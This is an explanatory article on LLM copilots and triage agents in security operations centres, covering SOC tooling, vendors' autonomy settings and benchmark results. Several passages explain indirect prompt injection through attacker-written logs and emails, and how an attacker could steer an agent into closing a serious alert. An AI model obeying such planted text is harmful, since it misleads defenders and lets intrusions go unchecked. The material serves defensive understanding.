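# LLM copilots in security operations centres and the risk of attacker-written telemetry

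## What is a security operations copilot?

A security operations copilot is an assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that helps a security team work through the alerts and logs its organisation's computers produce. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some copilots only answer an analyst's questions. Others, which practitioners call agents, choose and call software tools by themselves over several steps. Much of what either kind reads is text supplied by outsiders, such as the web address a visitor requested, the username someone tried at a login page, or the body of an email. Some of those outsiders are attackers the copilot is meant to help catch, and they can therefore write part of what it reads.

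### What a SOC does, and why it falls behind

Copilot users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC (ITSAP.00.500)*, SOC staff collect data from office machines, cloud services and sometimes industrial equipment, look for abnormal activity, and investigate what they find. If they find an intrusion, they begin containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common team size was only two to ten people, although 79% of SOCs operated around the clock.

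Much of the work is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a real attack, harmless, or in need of more investigation. Larger SOCs divide their analysts into tiers, with tier 1 doing the initial triage, tier 2 investigating what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 hunting for intruders and doing forensics. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually close view of tier 1, because two PhD students on the research team worked shifts as analysts in a university SOC during a fourteen-month study. They found that judging alerts took a small fraction of the time. Analysts spent most of a shift copying addresses and hostnames between browser tabs and waiting for results, because none of the systems were connected.

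Estimates of how many alerts a SOC receives vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption in SOCs, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes that other reports exceed 10,000 and that no standard benchmark exists. A Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, found an average of 4,330 a day for seven staff. They investigate 37% of them, as reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). The estimates probably differ partly because some count alerts before software filters and merges them, while others count what reaches an analyst.

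Even the alerts that are investigated seem to get little time. By the survey's figures, seven people handle 37% of 4,330 alerts, which is about 230 each, or two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an LLM system for investigating attacks, found in a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. Analysts call the result alert fatigue. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) connects it to staff leaving and to real incidents going unnoticed.

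Better detection rules would help only to a limited extent, because attacks account for so few of the records. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules accumulate exceptions, explains this with arithmetic from the researcher Axelsson. If a company's systems produce a million records in a day and ten come from an attack, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand raises about 1,010 alerts. Only about 1% of those alerts are real. With a false-alarm rate ten times lower, the share is still only about 9%.

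One working SOC, whose measurements *The Exclusion Ratchet* also cites, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen alerts a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that failed. In a further 49%, the rule matched what its author intended, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Identifying that last group takes knowledge of the organisation that the alert rarely contains, such as which administrator runs which script on which night.

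### The tools, in the order data passes through them

Security operations start with telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity. A web server logs every request, and a login service logs every attempt. Network sensors inspect passing traffic. Suricata, a widely used sensor, compares that traffic with signatures of known attacks. On laptops and servers, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records which programs start, what files they change and where they connect. It can also raise alerts.

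These records flow into the SIEM (security information and event management), the store where a SOC collects and searches its logs and alerts. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes, each source has its own format, so the SIEM has to parse the records, align their timestamps and standardise field names, because one device may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". The SIEM then applies rules to the cleaned records and raises an alert when one matches. Analysts can also search it directly in a query language. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, cites practitioners' reports of large companies taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Rules that are too narrow miss attacks, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers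 it more common for rules to be too broad and produce more alerts than analysts can handle.

Extended detection and response (XDR) products overlap with the SIEM. They combine telemetry from endpoints, identities, email, network and cloud, and can respond to threats through those same systems. They can usually group related alerts into one incident, so that a suspicious email, an odd login and a new program on the same person's laptop reach the analyst together.

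Response automation comes last, and the industry calls it SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A SOAR platform runs playbooks, which are lists of steps that staff write in advance for a particular kind of event. A playbook might quarantine a machine, block its traffic or revoke a password as soon as a certain alert appears. Automated containment is risky even without an LLM. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt the organisation's own services.

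### What the language model adds

A copilot sits on top of these tools. Its model works only from its training, which ended before today's alerts existed, and from its context window, the limited span of text it can take into account when writing a reply. Software around the model therefore has to fetch the relevant records, usually by querying the SIEM, and copy them into the context window next to the developer's standing instructions and the analyst's question, a step called retrieval.

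A model produces only text, so to search a database or isolate a laptop, it writes a short structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Developers call this a tool call, and an agent is essentially a model making tool calls in a loop until it has an answer.

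Banstola and colleagues built an agent that follows this loop. Given a ticket about a suspicious outside address, it checks the address with threat intelligence services, then queries the SIEM to find which internal machine communicated with it. It then uses that machine's network address to identify the device, looks up the device's owner, and drafts a report. Each query depends on the answer to the previous one. The agent can only call a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing else. Some commercial agents have wider permissions.

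An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved log lines as one stream of text. A developer can label the log lines as data, but the labels are also text in that stream. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that an LLM does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far.

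Older technologies had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person whistling the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Similarly, parameterised queries pass a command and a user's input to a database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Current LLMs have no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

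Indirect prompt injection misleads an LLM through text in the data it reads, without the attacker talking to it directly. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first fully described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker places text where an application is likely to retrieve it, and the text then affects somebody else's session. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own, and showed that planted text could influence which tools an application called. They also listed Microsoft's Security Copilot among the products that companies were releasing faster than they were adding safeguards, and named emails sent to automated spam detectors as one way to deliver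 an injection.

### An ordinary alert, from probe to verdict

A web shop's search box shows where such text could enter, although nothing is planted in this first example. When a visitor searches for a word, the shop's software inserts it into a database query. If the programmer wrote that step carelessly, a visitor can type fragments of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and the database will run them. This is called an SQL injection flaw, and it can expose every customer record the shop holds.

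Someone outside the company sends a few dozen searches containing SQL fragments to test whether the shop has the flaw. The web server logs each request like any other, recording the time, the sender's network address, the requested web address (including the search words), the browser's description of itself and the server's response code. A detection rule for SQL in search terms matches, and the SIEM raises an alert.

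The copilot receives the alert and retrieves the log lines behind it. It then queries for other activity around the same time. Eilertsen and colleagues, who tested an LLM workflow on web-server logs, used the 25 minutes before an alert and the five minutes after. The model writes a summary from the records in its context window: one outside address sent forty requests in three minutes, each with SQL in the search field, and the shop's server answered every one with an error page and sent no unusually large responses. The copilot proposes a verdict of a genuine attack attempt with no sign of success, and suggests blocking the address and asking the developers to check the search page. An analyst opens two or three of the log lines, agrees and closes the ticket.

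Copilots arrange these steps differently. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, describe a common and simple design in which the software puts a batch of logs in the context window and asks the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Eilertsen and colleagues used separate model calls to choose the queries, summarise the results and reach a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of another round. The verdict call received only the summary, so anything in the logs that the summary left out could not affect the verdict.

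In either design, the context window contains both the SOC's instructions and the prober's search words, which in this version are only evidence.

### From scripts to agents

In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop, Addington traces the automation of this work to the 2000s, when analysts wrote small scripts in languages such as Perl and Python. The scripts needed constant maintenance and took no account of the state of the systems they acted on. Addington dates the era of SOAR playbooks from 2015 to 2023 and calls the playbooks rigid, because they fail when an attack unfolds in a way their writers did not foresee.

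The first LLM assistants arrived in 2023. On 28 March, Microsoft announced Security Copilot, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's own security-specific model (Microsoft, 2023). An analyst typed a question and received an explanation, a summary or guidance on the next step. Microsoft cautioned that the answers could contain mistakes. It released the product worldwide in April 2024. Addington dates agents that query telemetry, form hypotheses and carry out responses from the same year.

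The newer tools work alongside the older ones. In the SOCs that *From Hype to ROI* models, playbooks and automatic lookups still reduce the number of alerts that reach an analyst or an LLM. Many SOCs also use AI less systematically than the word "agent" suggests. According to *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, Elastic's summary of that year's poll, 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

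Whoever writes a playbook decides every branch in advance, and the contents of a log only determine which branch runs. An agent chooses its next query, and sometimes its next action, after the model has processed the text it just retrieved. This lets the agent follow an attack nobody planned for, but it also gives whoever wrote the text some influence over where the investigation goes.

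## How are copilots deployed, and what may they do without asking?

The harm a misled copilot can do depends on what it is connected to and what it is allowed to change. Two copilots can be built on the same model, yet one might be allowed only to write a paragraph for an analyst to read, while the other can close the alert or disconnect a laptop from the network.

### Four forms of deployment

The simplest form is a chat assistant inside a console analysts already use, such as their SIEM or XDR product. It acts only when an analyst types a question or presses a button. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini in Google SecOps overview*, the Gemini-based assistant in Google's SIEM can summarise a case and suggest how to resolve it, answer questions about the product, and write or edit playbooks. A chat assistant typically searches with the permissions of the analyst who asked, so it cannot retrieve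 records that the analyst could not open. The answer goes back to the same analyst, who can check it against the logs. However, once someone saves and enables a playbook the assistant wrote or edited, the playbook runs on later alerts without anyone asking again.

A triage agent starts when an alert arrives, with no analyst present. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, similarly distinguishes the company's autonomous AI features from its assistive ones. Because the agent can't borrow an analyst's permissions, an administrator has to give it an identity of its own. For Microsoft's alert triage agent, the setup wizard can create an Agent ID, a kind of account made for AI agents, with a role that holds only the permissions the agent needs. The administrator can also connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that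 account's permissions. Microsoft recommends the Agent ID. The agent's output goes into the incident record, where anyone who later works on the incident will find it.

Some companies sell a copilot as a separate product that connects to tools from several makers. SentinelOne (2025), for example, announced that it would open its Purple AI assistant to other companies' SIEMs and data lakes, which are large stores of raw data. The customer usually gives such a product an account or access key for each tool, and these together determine what it can access and do. It may start on an alert, on a schedule or at an analyst's request, and it usually reports in its own console or in the customer's ticketing system. Microsoft also lets partner companies build agents that run inside Security Copilot. If such an agent reads data from Microsoft products, a Global Administrator, one of the customer's most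 powerful roles, must first approve the permissions it requests, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. This approval happens during setup and does not ensure that anyone reviews what the agent does afterwards.

A SOC can also connect a general-purpose model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to its security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data, so developers don't have to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. Whoever runs a tool puts a small program called an MCP server in front of it. When an application connects, the server sends a list of the functions it offers, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The application places this list in the model's context window. Tool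 calls then work as they do in any other agent, except that the server runs the function.

With a general model, the user usually starts the work, and the answer appears in their conversation, which may be outside the SOC's own records. MCP does not determine whose permissions a request carries, so a server may act under the user's own login or a shared account. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents calling MCP servers and other tools often act with users' own permissions. If an analyst's account can isolate computers and the server offers that function, the model can request it too. Security vendors now support MCP as well. CrowdStrike advertises that agents on its Falcon platform can use outside tools and that outside agents can use Falcon.

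### Four levels of authority

The form of deployment only partly determines what a copilot may do. Copilots can have four levels of authority. At the lowest level, a copilot answers questions by searching and explaining, but changes nothing. A copilot that recommends also proposes a verdict or a response, but a person has to carry out the response with their own tools. A copilot that acts after approval prepares an action, such as a request to disable a particular account, and ordinary software holds the request until someone approves it. A copilot that acts alone within limits carries out some actions without asking. Those limits might be its account's permissions, the types of alert it handles or a threshold the customer has set.

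A copilot that only recommends actions and one that acts after approval can look almost the same on an analyst's screen. With an approval button, one click carries out exactly what the model wrote, including the name of the account or computer. An analyst who has to find the account in another console has at least one more chance to notice that it is the wrong one.

These levels apply to individual tasks, so a single product can operate at several of them. An agent might close false alarms on its own but need approval to isolate a laptop. Closing an alert without asking counts as acting alone, even though it changes nothing on anyone's computer, because it usually means that no analyst will look at the alert.

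### What four makers allow

Microsoft gives the most detailed description of permissions. Its Security Alert Triage Agent works inside Defender, Microsoft's XDR product. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed three groups of alerts the agent could handle: emails that employees had reported as suspicious, more than fifty alerts about cloud systems, and three about identities. One of the identity alerts is for password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent, and the cloud and identity alerts, which Microsoft added later, were still in preview.

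When a supported alert arrives, the agent assigns it to itself, examines the evidence and records a verdict with an explanation. If the verdict is a real attack, the agent leaves the incident open for an analyst. If the verdict is a false alarm, the agent marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it without asking.

The agent needs permission to read basic security data and manage alerts. For email, it also needs to read messages and their metadata, such as the sender. Microsoft does not describe the agent taking any containment actions. Defender enforces its access controls outside the model, so they should hold whatever the model writes, but they restrict the agent only to the rights of the account it uses. If a customer connects an existing account with wider rights, the agent gets those rights too.

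Setting up the agent can also replace some fixed rules with an LLM's verdict on each alert. Many organisations have tuning rules that automatically resolve certain alerts. The agent skips alerts that are already resolved, so customers have to disable the rules that cover the alerts they want it to judge. Analysts can influence later verdicts, though only for email, by correcting the agent and giving a reason. The agent turns the reason into a "lesson", which the analyst can check before saving it to the agent's memory.

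In November 2026, Microsoft also released Perception, a platform of agents that simulate attacks, investigate incidents and coordinate repairs. One agent reconstructs an attack and recommends responses such as containing an account or isolating a device. People approve "critical" actions, but Microsoft (2026) does not list which actions those are. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) adds that playbooks can start automatically under conditions the customer sets, and that security teams decide which actions need approval.

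Microsoft has gone further in a separate Defender feature called vulnerability shielding, which temporarily protects systems with known flaws until their owners can install a patch. During an active attack, it applies controls autonomously. According to Microsoft, the feature was still in preview in November 2026 but on by default. The company describes it as AI-based, but that does not necessarily mean an LLM chooses the controls.

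Google's Triage and Investigation Agent reads a wider range of data but, by the company's description, changes less. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, as of November 2026, automatic investigation is on by default for customers who have opted into the agent. The agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late records can arrive, then makes a first assessment and stops there if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against Google's threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and runs further searches based on what it has found. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes. Supported sources include firewalls, web proxies, login services, endpoint products from many makers, and Suricata.

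The agent then gives a verdict, a confidence level and suggested next steps for an analyst. Google Cloud's description does not include containment or automatic closure. However, TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google saying that the agent supports alert closure and remediation flows. These accounts are compatible if the agent supplies a verdict and a separate playbook acts on it, which seems likely. In *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, Google Cloud promises that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions while AI automates other decisions and remediation work.

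CrowdStrike largely lets customers decide how much authority its Charlotte AI assistant has. The product datasheet *Charlotte AI* describes an assistant that triages detections from endpoints, identities and cloud systems, with users defining what it automates and under what conditions. When CrowdStrike introduced the triage feature, it wrote that analysts would retain control over final decisions. In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced investigations in which several agents examine different systems at once, share a memory and prepare response actions for an analyst to decide on.

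These investigations became generally available on 4 November. CrowdStrike (2026) announced that day that customers could set each agent or workflow anywhere from human approval to fully autonomous execution. When an agent calls a tool classed as sensitive, it pauses and requests approval. An analyst can approve the request, reject it with a written reason, or inspect the record of the agent's steps. Analysts can also stop an agent mid-task. CrowdStrike plans to extend approval from individual tool calls to whole agents and workflows, and to add a check for agents that step outside their intended scope, but neither feature was available when it made the announcement.

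SentinelOne makes the strongest claim of autonomous response. Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers* reports that when a threat exceeds a preset threshold, Purple AI starts an investigation, reaches a verdict and stops the threat, all without human intervention. The article is a trade-press report of a launch announcement, and it doesn't specify which responses "stops" includes or who sets the threshold. Both details matter because killing one program is a much smaller step than disconnecting a server.

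| Source, product and date | What it reads | What it may do alone | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Security Copilot triage agent, May 2026 | Supported email, cloud and identity alerts, and the content of reported emails | Classify alerts and resolve false positives | Investigating and responding to real attacks |
| Microsoft, Perception, November 2026 | Microsoft security data and some other makers' signals | Triage and investigate, including when a trigger starts a playbook | Approving critical actions |
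| Google Cloud, Triage and Investigation Agent, November 2026 | Alerts and logs from many makers, plus threat intelligence | Investigate and give a verdict | Following up the suggested next steps |
| CrowdStrike, Charlotte AI, November 2026 | Endpoint, identity, cloud, network and online-software data | Whatever the customer sets to fully autonomous | Approving calls to sensitive tools |
| Techzine on SentinelOne, Purple AI, undated | Data on SentinelOne's platform | Investigate, reach a verdict and stop threats above a threshold | Not specified |

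A buyer therefore cannot tell from a copilot's name what it may do without approval. Two SOCs may both run Charlotte AI, one requiring approval for every response and the other letting whole workflows run unattended. The meaning of "critical" can also vary where each customer decides which actions need approval.

### How far adoption has gone

The best available figures come from a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation. It found that 79% of SOCs used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The 79% would include a SOC whose analysts only occasionally ask a chatbot to explain a command. Neither figure measures how many SOCs let an agent close alerts, or how many let one contain an attack.

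Vendors' numbers are harder to interpret. Dropzone AI's figure of 39% in full production is close to the SANS figure for defined workflows, but Dropzone sells AI agents that investigate alerts and benefits if buyers believe their competitors already use them. The figure is also weak evidence of what the tools may do without asking, since a tool that only drafts summaries can be in production.

Google's agent moved quickly from trial to general release. It entered public preview on 12 November 2025 (Willner, 2025, *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*). TechInformed reports that, by Google's count, it had investigated more than 5 million alerts by the following June. How many organisations' alerts that represents depends on daily volume, which varies widely. It equals a year's alerts for about three organisations at 4,330 a day, the average in the Ponemon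 survey that Crogl commissioned, or for about 137 at 100 a day, the median in *From Hype to ROI*.

Microsoft claims that Perception's triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That figure measures the agent's coverage, not how many customers have turned it on or how often its verdicts are right.

### How much autonomy is wise?

The main argument for more autonomy is that attacks have become faster. Microsoft compares a recent phishing campaign with one from a year earlier that had comparable activity. The earlier campaign took about fourteen days, while the recent one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If an approval request waits an hour for an analyst, most of an attack like that is over. Microsoft chose these two campaigns when it was announcing a product, so they do not establish how fast a typical attack is. But even if only a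 minority of attacks are that fast, a SOC with a handful of staff will struggle to approve every response in time.

Software flaws create similar pressure. Business Standard reports that, according to Microsoft, researchers had a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, within about a day of the flaw's disclosure. Nearly two weeks later, about 29 million internet-facing services were still vulnerable to that flaw or a second one. A temporary protection that software applies automatically is attractive while services remain vulnerable, especially if it is narrow and easy to remove.

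The other argument is that many alerts are never investigated, including 63% of those in the Crogl survey. SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* argues that the shortage is in investigation rather than detection, and that coverage drops on nights and weekends, when attackers know to act. Even a mediocre investigation by an agent is probably an improvement for alerts that would otherwise get none.

All of these companies also earn money from the volume of AI work. Microsoft sells capacity in Security Compute Units, SentinelOne has introduced credits for AI work on its platform, CrowdStrike counts the credits each agent consumes, and Google meters the agent's token use for billing. An agent that runs on every alert uses more than an assistant that only answers questions, so these companies have a financial incentive to promote autonomy. Their case for it may still be right, but the incentive is a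 reason to want evidence from independent sources.

Automated containment calls for caution. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured SOAR platforms can disrupt an organisation's own services, and that warning applies at least as much to an agent that chooses its own steps. Makers therefore generally offer an approval step for high-impact actions. Approval helps only if the analyst has the time and information to judge the request, and the staff shortages that make autonomy attractive also make hurried approvals more likely.

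Automatic closure seems to get less attention, although its mistakes are harder to notice. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner will probably complain within minutes, but if it wrongly closes an alert, the SOC may not find out until the attack causes damage. Microsoft's triage agent sends analysts the alerts it considers real, so they check its false alarms in their normal work. To find the attacks it missed, somebody has to read the alerts it resolved. Microsoft supports such checks by logging the agent's reasoning and letting analysts filter for incidents it has handled, but the customer has to set aside time for them.

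Wrongly closing an alert does little harm if nobody would have opened it, but much more if an analyst would have investigated it. A SOC could reasonably let an agent close the low-priority alerts its analysts never reach, keep people on the alerts they currently investigate, and regularly review a sample of the closures. This would capture much of the benefit while limiting the harm from ordinary mistakes. It would protect less well against an attacker who can influence the agent's verdict, because that attacker would try to make a serious intrusion look like the kind of alert the agent may close.

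## How well do copilots work when nobody is trying to mislead them?

Copilots make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. These mistakes are the baseline for judging how many more an attacker causes, because an attacker has little reason to mislead a copilot that would have missed the attack anyway.

A triage agent can miss a real attack by closing its alert, or it can raise a false alarm. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and an agent that can act alone might respond by disconnecting a working server. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. For example, an agent that closed every alert would raise no false alarms but miss every attack.

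Researchers report both recall, the share of real attacks that the agent flags, and precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. Many papers combine them into an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

### An alert and a log summary are not enough

Eilertsen and colleagues, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, measured how much the software around a model contributes to its verdicts. They took two half-hour windows of logs from one web server in a public dataset. In one window, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. In the other, the dataset's labels show no attack. For both windows, the researchers invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour", to imitate a machine-learning detector that flags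 unusual activity without giving a reason.

The baseline test used four small, inexpensive models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model received the alert and a summary of the Suricata network log, with event totals, the most frequent signatures and the busiest addresses. Each model judged each window 100 times. In the 400 runs on the attack, no model gave a verdict of malicious.

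In most of those failures (264 of the 400 runs), the models answered "uncertain", which would have left the alert for an analyst. They answered "benign" in the other 136. Gemma called both windows benign every time.

The same models did much better inside the full workflow, where the model chooses up to four prepared database queries, can write one of its own, and picks keywords to search for in the server's text logs. The four models identified the attack in 93% of runs on average, from 81% for Gemma to 100% for GPT-5-mini, and called it benign in only 7 of 400 runs. The keyword search probably helped a lot. In one run, the model based its verdict partly on 286 failed logins for a single user, which a summary of network traffic would not show.

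The workflow was less useful on the harmless window. It almost never raised a false alarm (2 runs in 400), but it returned a verdict of "benign" in only 57% of runs. GPT-5-mini, which had been perfect on the attack, returned "uncertain" all 100 times, even though it requested a second round of searches in 98 of those runs. A SOC using GPT-5-mini this way would still have to check every harmless alert by hand.

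All the runs on the attack used the same logs, so the 93% measures how consistently the models recognised one attack, not the share of attacks the workflow would catch. The models also had instructions to look for repeated login failures and scanning, both of which this attack involved. An intruder who logs in once with a stolen password would leave much fainter traces, and the study did not test that case.

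### Five ways to investigate an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested agents on a larger and more varied set of alerts. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded enterprise telemetry in its original order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's rules raise alerts as they would on live data, and the records keep their original timestamps, so an agent can search for what happened before and after each alert. The dataset came with labels for the attack events, which let the researchers mark each alert as attack-related or benign. The agent receives one alert without these labels and has to decide what to search for, using a small set of functions on an MCP server.

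The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an LLM's investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Strategy | How it investigates | Tool calls allowed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | Missed 40.4% of attack alerts |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the previous result | 5 | Dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing |
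| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 5 per run | Missed 54.2% of attack alerts |
| Self-Refine | Criticises its own decision and revises it | 7 | Corrected 16 decisions in review but spoiled 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | Corrected 25 decisions in review but spoiled 132 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five strategies, had the highest F1 score, at 0.744. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and had the lowest score, at 0.371.

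One reason is that the agents treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour. Direct-Prompt dismissed 28% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 80% when none did. Empty searches barely changed any strategy's dismissal rate on benign alerts. Across the five strategies, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed investigations that retrieved no records.

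Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted what was already in its context window.

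The agents also put no extra effort into closing an alert, the decision that ends an investigation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were flagged by at least one strategy. Direct-Prompt flagged 134.

### Requiring more evidence before closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. A model called the Strategist requests searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a permanent record, which distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. The Strategist then gives a verdict and cites its evidence. Another model call, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides the case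 or asks for another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. An empty search alone does not count as evidence that the activity was harmless.

With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt missed 91. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than the 8.5% to 14.0% for the other strategies, but only 12 of those were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert, while Direct-Prompt cost less than 2 cents. A SOC with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in the Crogl survey, would spend about $470 a day on AIDA.

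The exchange between Adversary and Judge seems to have contributed little to catching attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. The Strategist had therefore already flagged every attack that AIDA caught. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens.

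Recall probably improved mostly because of the Strategist's instructions, which describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and warn against relying on empty searches. The tidier search results may also have helped. If the instructions are the main cause, a SOC could get much of the benefit just by changing what it tells a single agent, and could add a separate judge if it also wants fewer false alarms.

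AIDA's results cover a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of noisy web scanning. AIDA missed one of the two alerts about privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more rights on a computer. Two alerts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a SOC would care much more about privilege escalation than about another scan. In a second scenario from the same family of datasets, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

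A working SOC might also not want every scan escalated. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites measurements from one SOC where failed attack attempts alone produced at least 6,000 alerts a day. An agent that escalated all of them would score well on ALERT-BENCH but give analysts more alerts than they could handle.

Error rates also vary with the model and the task. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other models, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952 on the 300-alert test, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.656. GPT-5-mini never called the harmless window malicious in the Oslo study. But in *I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026), the same model raised false alarms on 16.4% of harmless alerts in a test about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller model the researchers had trained for the task. A SOC therefore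 can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own alerts.

### Following an attack through the logs

Triage ends with a yes-or-no decision, but analysts also have to work out how an attack unfolded. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests LLMs on this with logs from a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, simulated eight attacks that had happened elsewhere, including a ransomware campaign and the takeover of business email accounts. The resulting database has 57 tables.

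They then drew a graph for each attack, linking every alert to the accounts, computers, addresses and files it involved. In each question, the agent starts from one alert and has to find a detail connected to another. For example, it might start from a malicious document and have to find the address the attacker's program later contacted. To do this, the agent writes SQL queries and follows the links between records. Because the correct answers come from the graph, software can check the agent's answers against them.

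A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that includes an intermediate finding earns partial credit, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. An agent can therefore average 0.6 while answering fewer than 60% of questions correctly.

In the version for a July 2026 machine-learning conference, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best current score is probably higher. GPT-4.1, the model in the main ALERT-BENCH comparison, scored only 0.338, so newer models might also miss fewer attacks there. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete many of these investigations, although the logs contained the answers.

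### What Microsoft has measured with analysts and customers

Benchmarks measure an agent by itself, but a SOC also needs to know whether the agent helps its analysts work faster and better. Much of the published evidence on this comes from Microsoft's tests of its own products.

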